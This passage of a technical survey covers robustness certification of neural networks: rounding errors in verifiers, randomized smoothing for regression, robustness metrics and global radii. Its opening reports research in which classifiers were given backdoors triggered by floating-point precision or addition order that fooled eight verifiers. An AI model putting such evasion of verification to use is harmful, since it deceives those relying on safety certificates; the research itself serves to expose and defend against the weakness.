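Most neural networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number to a limited precision and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also affects the result. Adding 512 ones together and then adding 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ + 512, but starting from 2²⁴ and adding the ones individually leaves it at 2²⁴.

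Szász and colleagues added sums like these to a digit classifier so that a particular precision or order of addition would activate a backdoor that changes the labels. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. One version worked in 64-bit arithmetic and failed in 32-bit, and another did the reverse. A third version, run on a graphics processor with PyTorch, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

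They then ran eight verifiers on 100 test images, using a precision-based backdoor and three that depend on the order of addition:

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the "medium" column to luck, because they had proved that these methods are not guaranteed to cover every order of addition. The hard backdoor did not activate in any of the eight hardware and software set-ups they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still catch it because nobody can list every order a complex system might use.

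These failures required an attacker who could alter the network and knew something about where it would run. They do not show that rounding often breaks guarantees for honestly built networks. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem, but they note that bound propagation can be reliable if the deployed program always adds in the same order and the verifier exactly matches the program's order, precision and rounding.

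One remedy is to prove a slightly tighter tolerance than required. If rounding shifts the output by at most e at every input in the ball, it can add at most 2e to the measured change, because both the original and the perturbed output may be off. Proving a tolerance of τ − 2e for the exact network therefore guarantees τ for the running program. Uddin and colleagues do this for small networks. Their rounding errors are around 10⁻¹³, and they repeat the main proofs for their smallest model with a margin of 10⁻⁹.

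An upper bound needs no such margin if the counterexample also breaks the tolerance in the deployed program.

### A certifier that accounts for rounding

For larger networks, finding a limit on the rounding error is the hard part. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, first tested whether the problem arises without tampering. A search on the three networks from the Dafny study, run in 32-bit arithmetic, found inputs that broke the exact certifier's guarantees, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no violations.

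Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 images, but 24 of them had counterexamples. Similar changes gave 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for the photograph classifier.

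Murray's certifier adds a separate allowance E for rounding, both at x0 and at every other input in the ball. A larger Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The certifier certifies the label if the top score exceeds every other score by more than Lδ + E. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the running program gives the same label to every input within δ that the number format can represent, and that no intermediate value overflows. By the same reasoning, a regression output would stay within its tolerance τ if Lδ + E were at most τ.

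The allowance for rounding error makes some inputs impossible to certify. The share of certified test inputs fell by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points on five of the six networks, and from 46.1% to 18.9% on the sixth, the photograph network. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and the photographs' L2 norm is about 207 times δ, the distance Murray checked, compared with 35 times for one of the handwriting networks. Running the photograph network on the same input in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual rounding error raised the share to 33.0%.

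Murray compared this version with ERAN, the only other public verifier Murray knew of that accounts for rounding on networks of this size. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and each tool certified. "Adjusted" is a version of ERAN that Murray modified to allow for less rounding error than a sound 32-bit proof requires.

| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit adjusted | ERAN, 32-bit as released |
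|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 | 0.02 |
| Photographs | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 | 0 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

ERAN's bounds are tighter for the photographs in exact arithmetic, but it adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. Murray's certifier was also faster. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the adjusted ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Preparing the photograph network took about 20 seconds instead of 19 hours.

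ERAN had the easier task in this comparison, because it checked an L∞ ball that fits inside the L2 ball. But all five networks had been trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which favours Murray's certifier. Its bounds could be much looser on ordinary networks.

Neither tool lost any certificates by accounting for rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python code that has not been verified this way.

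Most verifiers still assume exact arithmetic. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV among them, so most of the verification results in earlier sections are guarantees about an idealised network with no rounding error. For an untampered network in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, rounding is likely to matter mainly when the radius is tiny or the proof succeeds by a very small margin.

### Unsuitable norms and wrong outputs

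Even with a perfect verifier, a reported radius covers only perturbations that are small in the chosen norm. The digit images above have 784 pixels, and the certified L2 distance is 0.3 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. A single pixel can therefore change by 76 of its 255 brightness levels, but making the whole image 3 levels brighter exceeds the radius, because that change has an L2 length of 0.33. The guarantee therefore covers almost no changes in lighting.

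The experiments on language transformers changed the list of numbers that represents a word, but most lists near the original do not correspond to any word. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* acknowledges that the ball may contain few meaningful words, which limits how well the reported radii measure robustness to real changes in a sentence. The paper suggests combining the verifier with methods that build the input region around actual words.

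A radius also doesn't show whether the original output was right. A model that always returns the same number has an infinite radius for every tolerance. Murray's tests include a more realistic case, a network that sorts particle collisions into two classes. In exact arithmetic, the certifier proved that the label was stable for 82.9% of the 500,000 test cases, but only 62.7% were both stable and correct. For about 101,000 collisions, the network gave the wrong label and no perturbation within the certified distance would have changed it.

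## Radii for regression models smoothed with random noise

Complete verifiers need a network's weights and often run out of time on large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the ability to run the model, but it changes the model in the process. It replaces f with its average over noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every input

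To estimate g(x), one adds fresh noise to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. Any certified radius applies to the smoothed model g, so g is the model to deploy.

Smoothing a model with random noise removes jumps in its output. The step function f from earlier is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. At x0 = 0.45 with τ = 0.1, its radius is 0.05, because its output jumps by 1 at 0.5. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, the smoothed output g(x) is the probability that x plus noise reaches 0.5. It rises gradually from 0.46 at x0 to 0.56 at x = 0.576, so the radius of g is about 0.126. At a distance of 0.1 from x0, g is still within the tolerance but f may be off by ten times the tolerance, so someone who deploys f can't rely on a certificate for g.

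Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily when the move is small compared with σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that a small shift can change the output of f arbitrarily but cannot change a distribution of points much. The overlap depends only on σ and the L2 length of the move, so samples taken around x0 can bound g at untested inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the same reasoning holds for any architecture.

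The method was first used for classifiers, where g returns the most common label among the noisy copies. If that label has a share pA above one half, the label radius of g is at least σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) in the L2 norm, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. A regression model outputs numbers rather than labels, so it needs a different argument.

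### A radius from the variance

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify a distance R from x0 within which the smoothed model g changes by at most τ, so R is a lower bound on r(τ) for g. The simplest version needs only σ, τ and an upper bound C on the variance of f's output when the noise is added to x0.

The bound takes three steps:

1. Let w be the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one. The average of f over the shifted cloud equals the average of w · f over the original.
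2. The average of w is 1, so the change in g is the average of (w − 1) · (f − g(x0)).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)² times the average of (f − g(x0))². For Gaussian noise and a move of length R, the first average is exp(R²/σ²) − 1. The second is at most C.

The change in g is therefore at most √(C · (exp(R²/σ²) − 1)). Setting this equal to τ and solving for R gives

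R = σ · √(log(1 + τ²/C))

with the natural logarithm. Zhang and Frank derive the formula by finding the worst possible f, which is the one where f − g(x0) is proportional to w − 1. For that function the bound is exact, so no method that knows only the variance can certify more.

With σ = 0.5, C = 0.04 and τ = 0.1, τ²/C is 0.25 and R is about 0.24. For the step function, C is 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.25, and R is 0.099, compared with a true radius of 0.126.

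### Adding the gradient

A tighter bound also uses G, the length of the gradient of g at x0, which is how fast g changes in its steepest direction. We can estimate the gradient from the same samples, because it equals the average of f(x0 + e) · e/σ².

The idea is to split w − 1 into a part that is linear in the noise and a remainder. The linear part changes g by at most R · G. The remainder can act only on the variance that a straight slope does not explain, which is C − σ²G². Together they give

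change in g ≤ R · G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

The first square root always exists for the true values, because a slope of G produces a variance of at least σ²G².

No simple formula gives R here, but the right-hand side rises with R, so bisection finds the point where it reaches τ. For the same example with G = 0.2, starting from the interval 0 to 1:

| R tested | Bound on the change | Compared with τ = 0.1 |
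|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.247 | too large |
| 0.25 | 0.082 | within |
| 0.375 | 0.151 | too large |
| 0.3125 | 0.114 | too large |
| 0.28125 | 0.097 | within |

The search converges to about 0.29, up from 0.24. Each step only evaluates the formula, without calling a verifier or running the model, so no step can time out or return "unknown".

A smaller gradient does not always mean a larger radius. In this example, R is 0.40 at G = 0, falls to 0.236 near G = 0.38, and rises again to 0.25 at G = 0.4, the largest value the variance allows. The variance-only formula has to use the G that gives the smallest radius. Zhang and Frank do the same within an interval when G is known only to lie in that interval.

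If the output has known limits, such as −180° to 180° for an angle, the worst possible f must stay within them, which can raise the radius further. This version has no closed formula even for the change in g, so that change is computed at each step by a small numerical optimisation. The experiments on digits and faces below use this version.

### Certificates for an accepted region

Earlier work on regression bounded a probability instead. In *RS-Reg*, Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) let the user choose a probability P and an accepted region for the output, such as everything within τ of a reference value. They then look for a distance the input can move while a noisy output still lands in the region with probability at least P. The certificate is probabilistic because up to 1 − P of the outputs may miss the region.

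Each noisy output is now either accepted or rejected, so the theory for classifiers applies almost unchanged. If a share pA of the outputs around x0 is accepted, the certified L2 radius is

σ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(P))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 99% and P = 90%, the radius is 0.52. If P is 50%, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the one for classifiers.

This result covers a single noisy run of f. An average over several runs is harder to certify because one extreme output can move it outside the accepted region. Rekavandi and colleagues therefore assume that the outputs have known limits, and for a finite number of samples they also widen the region. They tested this on a system that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. The tolerance was 5 metres, but the certificate for the averaged output allowed 15 metres.

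In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) replace the average with a trimmed mean. They sort the n noisy outputs, discard a share α from each end and average the rest. With n = 50 and α = 0.2, this removes the ten lowest and ten highest outputs. If at most ten outputs are outside the accepted interval, trimming removes them all, even if they are on the same side, so the trimmed mean must be inside.

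If each output has a 90% chance of being accepted, the trimmed mean in this example has at least a 99% chance. Someone who wants 99% for the final prediction can therefore use 90% in the radius formula. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 99.5%, the certified radius is 0.65 for the trimmed mean, compared with 0.12 for a single output.

On the camera task, α-smoothing gave almost the same results as *RS-Reg* without widening the 5-metre region. Some images had negative radii, which means the method could not certify the required probability even without a perturbation. The example images with little or no certified radius had poor lighting, awkward viewpoints or obstructions.

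### Which output should be the reference?

Zhang and Frank object that these certificates center the accepted region on the base model's output f(x0), or on the true value, even though the user deploys the smoothed model. For the deployed model, the tolerance has to be measured from the smoothed prediction. Suppose f(x0) is 10, the smoothed prediction is 12 and the tolerance is 3. The accepted region around f(x0) runs from 7 to 13, so the smoothed prediction could fall by 5 and still be acceptable, while a rise of 1.5 would count as a failure.

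The smoothed prediction is itself random, and Zhang and Frank point out that moving the region's centre to it breaks the independence the proofs rely on. Estimating the centre from one batch of samples and pA from another would seem to avoid this problem, but the guarantee would then refer to the estimated centre.

They also object that counting outputs as inside or outside the region discards information. An output just outside counts the same as one a thousand times farther away, and the count gives no information about the slope of g.

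α-smoothing works for any model that one can run, puts no limits on the outputs and remains valid for small samples. Rekavandi and colleagues used only ten noisy outputs per prediction in the camera tests, and their guarantee accounts for the randomness of those ten. Zhang and Frank certify the exact average g, which nobody can compute. If the outputs have a variance of 0.04, an average of ten has a standard error of 0.063, more than half of a tolerance of 0.1, and it takes 10,000 outputs to reduce the error to 0.002. A trimmed mean is also less sensitive to rare extreme outputs, which inflate C and so shrink the radius from the variance formula.

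### Rotated digits and faces

Zhang and Frank compared the methods on a network of about 50,000 parameters that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. They used 100 test images, ten of each digit, with a tolerance of 10° and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives the mean certified L2 radius in normalised pixel units.

| Noise σ | Variance only | Variance and gradient | α-smoothing |
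|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.120 |
| 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.207 | 0 |

α-smoothing is the best method at the lowest noise level. It fails at high noise because too few individual outputs stay within 10° of f(x0). The gradient method can use much more noise, since it needs only the average to be stable.

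The main comparison set the success probability at 90% for every method and used the best σ for each. The gradient method had a mean radius of 0.210, against 0.120 for α-smoothing, and a larger radius on 94 of the 100 images. On six of those 94, α-smoothing certified nothing. But for α-smoothing, the 90% is the chance that a prediction lands in the accepted region, while for the gradient method it is the confidence that the certificate is correct.

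For a change that is equal in all 784 pixels, a radius of 0.21 allows only 0.0075 per pixel.

In the table's σ = 0.06 row, the gradient method certifies a smaller radius than the variance method. This is unexpected, because knowing the gradient can never lower the exact radius. Errors in estimating the gradient are a likely cause.

The second task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph, using an existing model without retraining. With a tolerance of 6 years, the mean radius was 2.15 for the gradient method, 1.65 with the variance alone and 0.82 for α-smoothing. α-smoothing certified nothing on 59 of the 100 faces, but it had the larger radius on 24, usually by a small margin.

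### Failure probability and sample size

The formulas are exact, but C and G are estimated from random samples, so a certificate can be wrong by chance. Zhang and Frank split the permitted failure probability equally between the two estimates, for example 5% each for a total of 10%. The 10% applies to each input separately, so up to ten certificates in a hundred could be wrong. To be 90% sure that all hundred are right, a user would have to allow only 0.1% for each certificate.

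*RS-Reg* and α-smoothing need only the share of accepted outputs, for which the Clopper–Pearson method gives a valid lower bound at any sample size. But a small sample limits the radius. The camera tests of α-smoothing used 100 samples and 75% confidence, so even if all 100 outputs are accepted, the lower bound on pA is only 98.6%. At 95% confidence it would be 97.0%.

No comparably tight method exists for variances and gradients without further assumptions. Zhang and Frank use confidence intervals that become accurate only as the sample grows, and they acknowledge that these intervals are not guaranteed to be strictly valid. Rare outputs can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose f returns 1,000 for one noisy copy in 100,000 and 0 for the rest. The true variance is about 10, but 90% of the time a sample of 10,000 will not include the rare output. The estimated variance is then 0, which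 would make the radius infinite.

On one digit image, the certified radius was within 10% of its large-sample value with 5,000 samples and within 5% with 10,000. Computing a certificate took 5 to 10 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and most of that time was spent running the model. Certificates for classifiers have often used more samples. *RRISE* (2026) cites up to 100,000 per photograph, or more than 1,500 processor-hours for 50,000 photographs, and trains a second network to predict the result instead.

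The gradient is harder to estimate than the variance when there are many inputs. For one face, with σ = 0.06, Zhang and Frank report a variance of 0.971 and a squared gradient length of 769. These cannot both be right, because that variance limits the squared length to about 270. The reported radius of 0.1088 is still safe if the variance is right, because it exactly matches the result of the variance-only formula, so using the gradient did not improve the radius for this face.

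Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5, using certificates with 95% confidence. For 18 of the 100 images, the attack found no violation up to a distance of 5. For the other 82, it found violations at 3.4 times the certified radius on average, so the certificates are conservative. But on two images it found a violation inside the certified radius, in one case at 39% of it. They attribute both to sampling error, and two failures in 100 is within the permitted rate, but an error of a few per cent would not explain a violation at 39% of the radius. The test also did not check the certified quantity directly, because the attack averaged angles around the circle, so that −175° and 175° average to 180°, while the certificate treats them as ordinary numbers with an average of 0°.

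### The cost in accuracy

Smoothing changes predictions wherever f is curved. At x = 1, where the slope of Model A rises from 1 to 4, noise with σ = 0.5 raises the average output from 1 to about 1.6, because an increase in x raises the output four times as much as an equal decrease lowers it. More noise usually allows a larger certified radius but also increases this distortion.

On the digits, the loss of accuracy was modest. At σ = 0.75, the smoothed prediction was within 10° of the true angle and had a certified radius of at least 0.15 for 95% of the images, compared with 39% for α-smoothing at its best noise level. Among images with a certified radius of at least 0.05, the mean error was 4.4° for the gradient method and 3.6° for α-smoothing, which used less noise.

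The age model's average error was 6.7 years before smoothing, and it grew as the noise level σ increased. One 26-year-old's estimated age rose from 26.6 to 28.2 at the lowest noise level. The large radii for faces all come from the highest noise level. Zhang and Frank selected that level because it gave the largest mean radius, and they set no limit on the error. This rule favours heavy smoothing, since enough noise can hide the face and leave a nearly constant prediction.

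Smoothing can also improve accuracy. In the camera tests, trimming removed bad outputs, and the smoothed model's median error was lower than the base model's at every perturbation size that Rekavandi and colleagues checked. If retraining is possible, they suggest training the base model on noisy inputs with the original answers, so that it performs better on the noisy copies used in smoothing.

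## From the radius at one input to the robustness of a model

A radius describes a model at one input. For τ = 2, Model A has a radius of 1.25 at x0 = 0 but only 0.5 at x0 = 1, where the output starts to rise four times as fast. One can describe the whole model by summarising the radii at a sample of inputs, or by looking for a distance that is safe at every input in a domain.

### Summarising a sample of radii

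Let r₁ to rₙ be the radii at n inputs, all in the same norm and for the same tolerance or label condition.

| Summary | Formula | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n | A few large radii can hide many small ones |
| Minimum | the smallest rᵢ | Depends on one input, and can only fall as the sample grows |
| Quantile | the largest δ that a share 1 − q of the inputs withstand | Ignores how small the radii below it are |
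| Robust accuracy | the share of inputs that stay correct at one fixed δ | Depends on the choice of δ |
| Distribution | F(δ), the share of radii below δ, for every δ | A curve rather than a number, so two models may have no clear order |

Here are the label radii of two made-up classifiers at ten inputs, all correctly classified:

| Model | Radii, smallest first |
|---|---|
| E | 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08 |
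| F | 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.20 |

Two of each model's ten radii are smaller than δ = 0.05 and eight are larger, so both models have a robust accuracy of 80% at that distance. The distribution curve has the value F(0.05) = 0.2 there, and for correctly classified inputs robust accuracy is always 1 − F(δ). At other distances, the two models' robust accuracies differ widely.

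| Summary | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at δ = 0.025 | 100% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at δ = 0.05 | 80% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at δ = 0.09 | 0% | 60% |
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantile for q = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.104 |

Model E is the better choice if the noise stays below 0.03, and Model F if it can reach 0.09.

The robust accuracy curves of real networks can cross in the same way. In their 2025 study of label radii, Bosman and colleagues compared two digit-classification networks on training images. At δ = 0.012, one had a robust accuracy of 100% and the other 93%. At δ = 0.04, the first dropped to 49% and the second to 66%.

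The minimum was very unstable. Among the twelve networks, net_256x4 tied for the smallest minimum on the training images (0.001) but had the largest on the test images (0.011). No network's mean differed by more than 0.007 between the two sets.

Papers also differ in how they treat inputs that the model gets wrong without any perturbation. Robust accuracy often counts them as failures, while averages of label radii usually leave them out. This choice can change which model looks more robust. Bosman and colleagues trained one digit network on single-step attacks and another of the same design on projected gradient descent. The first classified all 100 test images correctly and had a mean radius of 0.223. The second had a mean radius of 0.290, but only over the 77 images it classified correctly. If the other 23 are given a radius of zero, its mean is also 0.223.

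### The shape of the distribution

If radii follow a known distribution, a modest sample is enough to estimate how many inputs have very small ones. Bosman and colleagues looked for such a distribution in the radii they had found for 12 conventionally trained digit networks, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions and rejects a match if the gap is too large to be chance. For 11 of the 12 networks, it did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve, so that most radii are fairly small and a few are much larger.

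This is weak evidence, because 100 radii are too few to reveal moderate departures from a curve. When Bosman and colleagues took 400 further images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported the log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of rounded values. They may be right, but larger samples also reveal real differences that smaller ones miss.

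The radii on training and test images did not differ significantly for any of the 12 networks, so the training images may be a reasonable guide to new images of the same kind. But the mean radius was lower on the test images for ten networks and the same for the other two, which suggests a small difference. All the networks used the same two sets of images, so the test images may simply have been harder.

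The radii of most adversarially trained networks did not fit the log-normal shape. Only one of the eight digit classifiers passed the test for log-normality on both training and test images. Six of the nine networks for photographs and traffic signs passed on both, but for four of those six the verifier returned no result at all on roughly half the test images, and a small sample makes the test easier to pass. The six other conventionally trained networks that could be tested each failed on at least one set. Time-outs made many of the recorded radii smaller than their true values, so the true shapes remain unknown.

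A distribution of radii also leaves out which inputs have the small radii, so two networks with identical distributions can be fragile on different images. Across pairs of the 12 networks, the rank correlation between radii on the same test images averaged 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### A quantile as the single score

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, propose a quantile for comparing networks. For a permitted failure rate q, the robustness margin is the distance δ_q for which

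P(r < δ_q) = q

where r is the label radius of a randomly chosen, correctly classified input. With q = 0.05, 95% of such inputs keep their label up to that distance. (This margin is a distance between inputs, not the difference between two scores.) Robust accuracy starts from a distance and gives a share of inputs, while the robustness margin starts from a share and gives a distance. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that q is easier to choose than δ, because engineers already work with acceptable failure rates. They accept that a different q can change which network comes out ahead.

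They give two ways to estimate the margin. One sorts the radii and uses two of them as the ends of a confidence interval. For q = 0.05, 95% confidence and 100 radii, these are the second-smallest and the eleventh-smallest. For 20 radii, the formula gives the smallest and the fourth-smallest, but that interval contains the true margin only about 63% of the time. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 random inputs belongs to the weakest 5%, in which case the whole interval is too high. The other method assumes the radii are log-normally distributed and calculates the interval from the mean and spread of their logarithms, so it uses every radius.

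To test both methods, Kielhöfer and colleagues took about 1,000 radii for each of three digit networks and drew random samples of 10 to 850. The sorting method needed at least 200 radii to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the log-normal method needed about 100. With fewer than 20 radii, the sorting method tended to rank one network as more robust than another even when their margins were equal.

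One of the three networks was net_256x4, the only one of the original 12 that had failed the log-normal test. The log-normal method's intervals still overlapped the value from a large sample, so the method may tolerate some departure from a log-normal distribution. Kielhöfer and colleagues would like to see it tested on more networks.

Computing a hundred radii one after another would take almost eight days at the average speed of Bosman and colleagues' search with two parallel queries. Kielhöfer and colleagues therefore recommend adding radii only until the two networks' intervals stop overlapping. But each comparison is another chance to wrongly conclude that one network is more robust, so the analyst has to correct for repeated comparisons to keep the stated confidence.

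### The case against the average certified radius

Researchers in randomised smoothing often rank classifiers by average certified radius, the mean of the certified L2 radii over a data set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should abandon this metric.

The first example is a classifier that always returns the same label. On a data set with two equally common classes, it is right half the time. For the inputs it gets right, pA, the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, is 1, so only the number of copies limits the certified radius. With enough copies, the average certified radius of this useless classifier can be as large as one likes.

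They compare it with a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, using noise with σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | pA = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order of the two classifiers changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always has the higher average. With the usual 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9. The other classifier's average can never exceed 1.28, although its smoothed version labels every input correctly.

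This happens because the certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), rises steeply as pA approaches 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

Sun and colleagues then used this to train a classifier of small photographs. Partway through training, they discarded the images with low pA, then began sampling the easiest images more often and searching for noise that still caused errors. At all three noise levels, the classifier had the highest average certified radius of any method they compared. At σ = 0.5 it reached 0.760, compared with 0.562 for ordinary training on noisy images. However, it classified 59.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 68.7% for the ordinary version. It did better at large radii. At a radius of 1, it was certifiably correct on 38.9% of images, compared with 23.7% for the ordinary version.

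At low noise (σ = 0.25), discarding the hard images lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.2% when used alone, and it raised the share certified at a radius of 0.25 from 66.7% to 69.3%. The search for harmful noise, used alone, lowered accuracy to 76.7%.

The choice of score has affected published claims. Sun and colleagues reviewed ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised their models and claimed the best results to date. Seven based the claim on the average certified radius, although they had not improved certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, or the distribution of pA from many noisy copies. One model is then clearly better only if it is ahead along the whole curve.

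The problem with averaging also arises without smoothing. A constant classifier has an infinite label radius at every input it gets right, so the mean of its exact radii is infinite, even though its robust accuracy is never higher than its ordinary accuracy.

### The global radius

A sample can miss the inputs where a model is weakest. The global radius covers every input in a domain X:

R(τ) = sup { δ ≥ 0 : |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ τ for all x and x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ }

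Both inputs vary. A distance meets this condition exactly when it is safe at every x0 in the domain, so R(τ) is the greatest lower bound of the local radii in the domain. Katz and colleagues instead call a model globally robust at one chosen distance if that distance is safe.

For Model A on the domain from −5 to 5 with τ = 2, the global radius is 0.5, compared with a radius of 1.25 at x0 = 0. The slope is never above 4, so no two inputs within 0.5 of each other can have outputs more than 2 apart. The global radius can't be larger because the outputs at 1 and 1.5 are 1 and 3, which are exactly 2 apart, and moving the second input any farther breaks the tolerance. At 1.51, the output is 3.04.

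The global radius depends on the domain as much as on the model. Between −5 and 1, Model A has a slope of 1 everywhere, and its global radius is 2.

A ReLU network has a global radius above zero, because R(τ) is at least τ/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the network. If a model's output jumps by more than τ, as the step function's output does at x = 0.5 when τ = 0.5, the global radius is zero. An ordinary classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary, so its global label radius is also zero. A useful global guarantee for labels therefore has to leave out inputs near the boundary, as Cheng and colleagues' classifier-wide bound does.

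### Two copies of one network

To test a global distance, a solver needs two copies of the network with the same weights, one for x and one for x′. The conditions require both inputs to be in the domain and within δ of each other, and their outputs to be more than τ apart. In the mixed-integer encoding, every unstable unit needs a 0-or-1 variable in each copy. With n such units per copy, there are up to 2²ⁿ cases instead of 2ⁿ. For ten units, that is about a million instead of 1,024. More units are also unstable, because the inputs range over the whole domain instead of a small ball.

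Bounding each copy's output separately doesn't help, because the bounds don't depend on how close the inputs are. On the domain from −5 to 5, Model A's output ranges from −5 to 17, so separate bounds allow a difference of 22 even for a tiny δ.

Bounding the difference between the copies at each unit works much better. If the inputs to a ReLU differ by d, its outputs differ by at most |d|. In Model A, x and ReLU(x − 1) can each differ by at most δ between the copies, so the model's outputs differ by at most δ + 3δ = 4δ. For τ = 2, this certifies δ = 0.5, which is the true global radius.

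In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu add links of this kind between the two copies and replace many of the exact ReLU conditions with linear ones. Their method fixes δ and computes an upper bound on the output change, so it bounds a global worst-case error rather than a global radius.

The first tests used small networks that predict cars' fuel consumption. Reluplex took 8 hours for a network with 16 hidden units and more than 24 hours for one with 32. Exact mixed-integer programming solved the 32-unit network in 74 seconds. Neither exact method finished the 64-unit network within 24 hours, while the linked encoding took 50 seconds. On the four networks with a known exact answer, the linked encoding's bounds were 13% to 40% too high.

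On digit networks with up to 5,824 hidden units, the computation took 3.3 to 4.8 hours. The resulting bounds are 1.7 to 2.9 times the largest change that an attack found, and the true value lies between that change and the bound.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car that follows another car and uses camera images to estimate the distance between them. The controller is safe as long as the estimate is off by at most 0.14. The network's largest error on their data was 0.073, which leaves 0.067 for the effect of perturbed pixels. They proved that perturbations of up to δ = 2/255 change the estimate by at most 0.0568, so the global radius for τ = 0.067 is at least 2/255.

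In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of that size, the error never exceeded 0.14. With attacks of 5/255 it sometimes exceeded 0.14, and with 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state. The safety proof also relies on 0.073, which is only the largest error in a data set, so the error on a new image could be larger.

### VHAGaR and confident predictions

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) presents VHAGaR, a tool for classifiers that also fixes the perturbation and solves for an output quantity. It looks for the smallest score margin such that every input classified with at least that margin keeps its label under the perturbation. The perturbation can be an L∞ change, a brightness shift, a rotation or a black patch.

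VHAGaR encodes the network twice and then removes as much duplication as it can. If the perturbation blackens a single pixel, for example, any unit that does not depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one 0-or-1 variable can serve for both. VHAGaR also runs an attack that takes a varied set of images and changes them to increase their margins while looking for perturbations that flip the label. The best image the attack finds gives the solver a lower bound to start from.

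With a three-hour limit, the average gap between VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou's, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast. Its lower bounds were also 9.2 times as large as those from testing the images in a data set, so sampling had badly underestimated how confident a network can be and still change its label.

### Searching for the global radius

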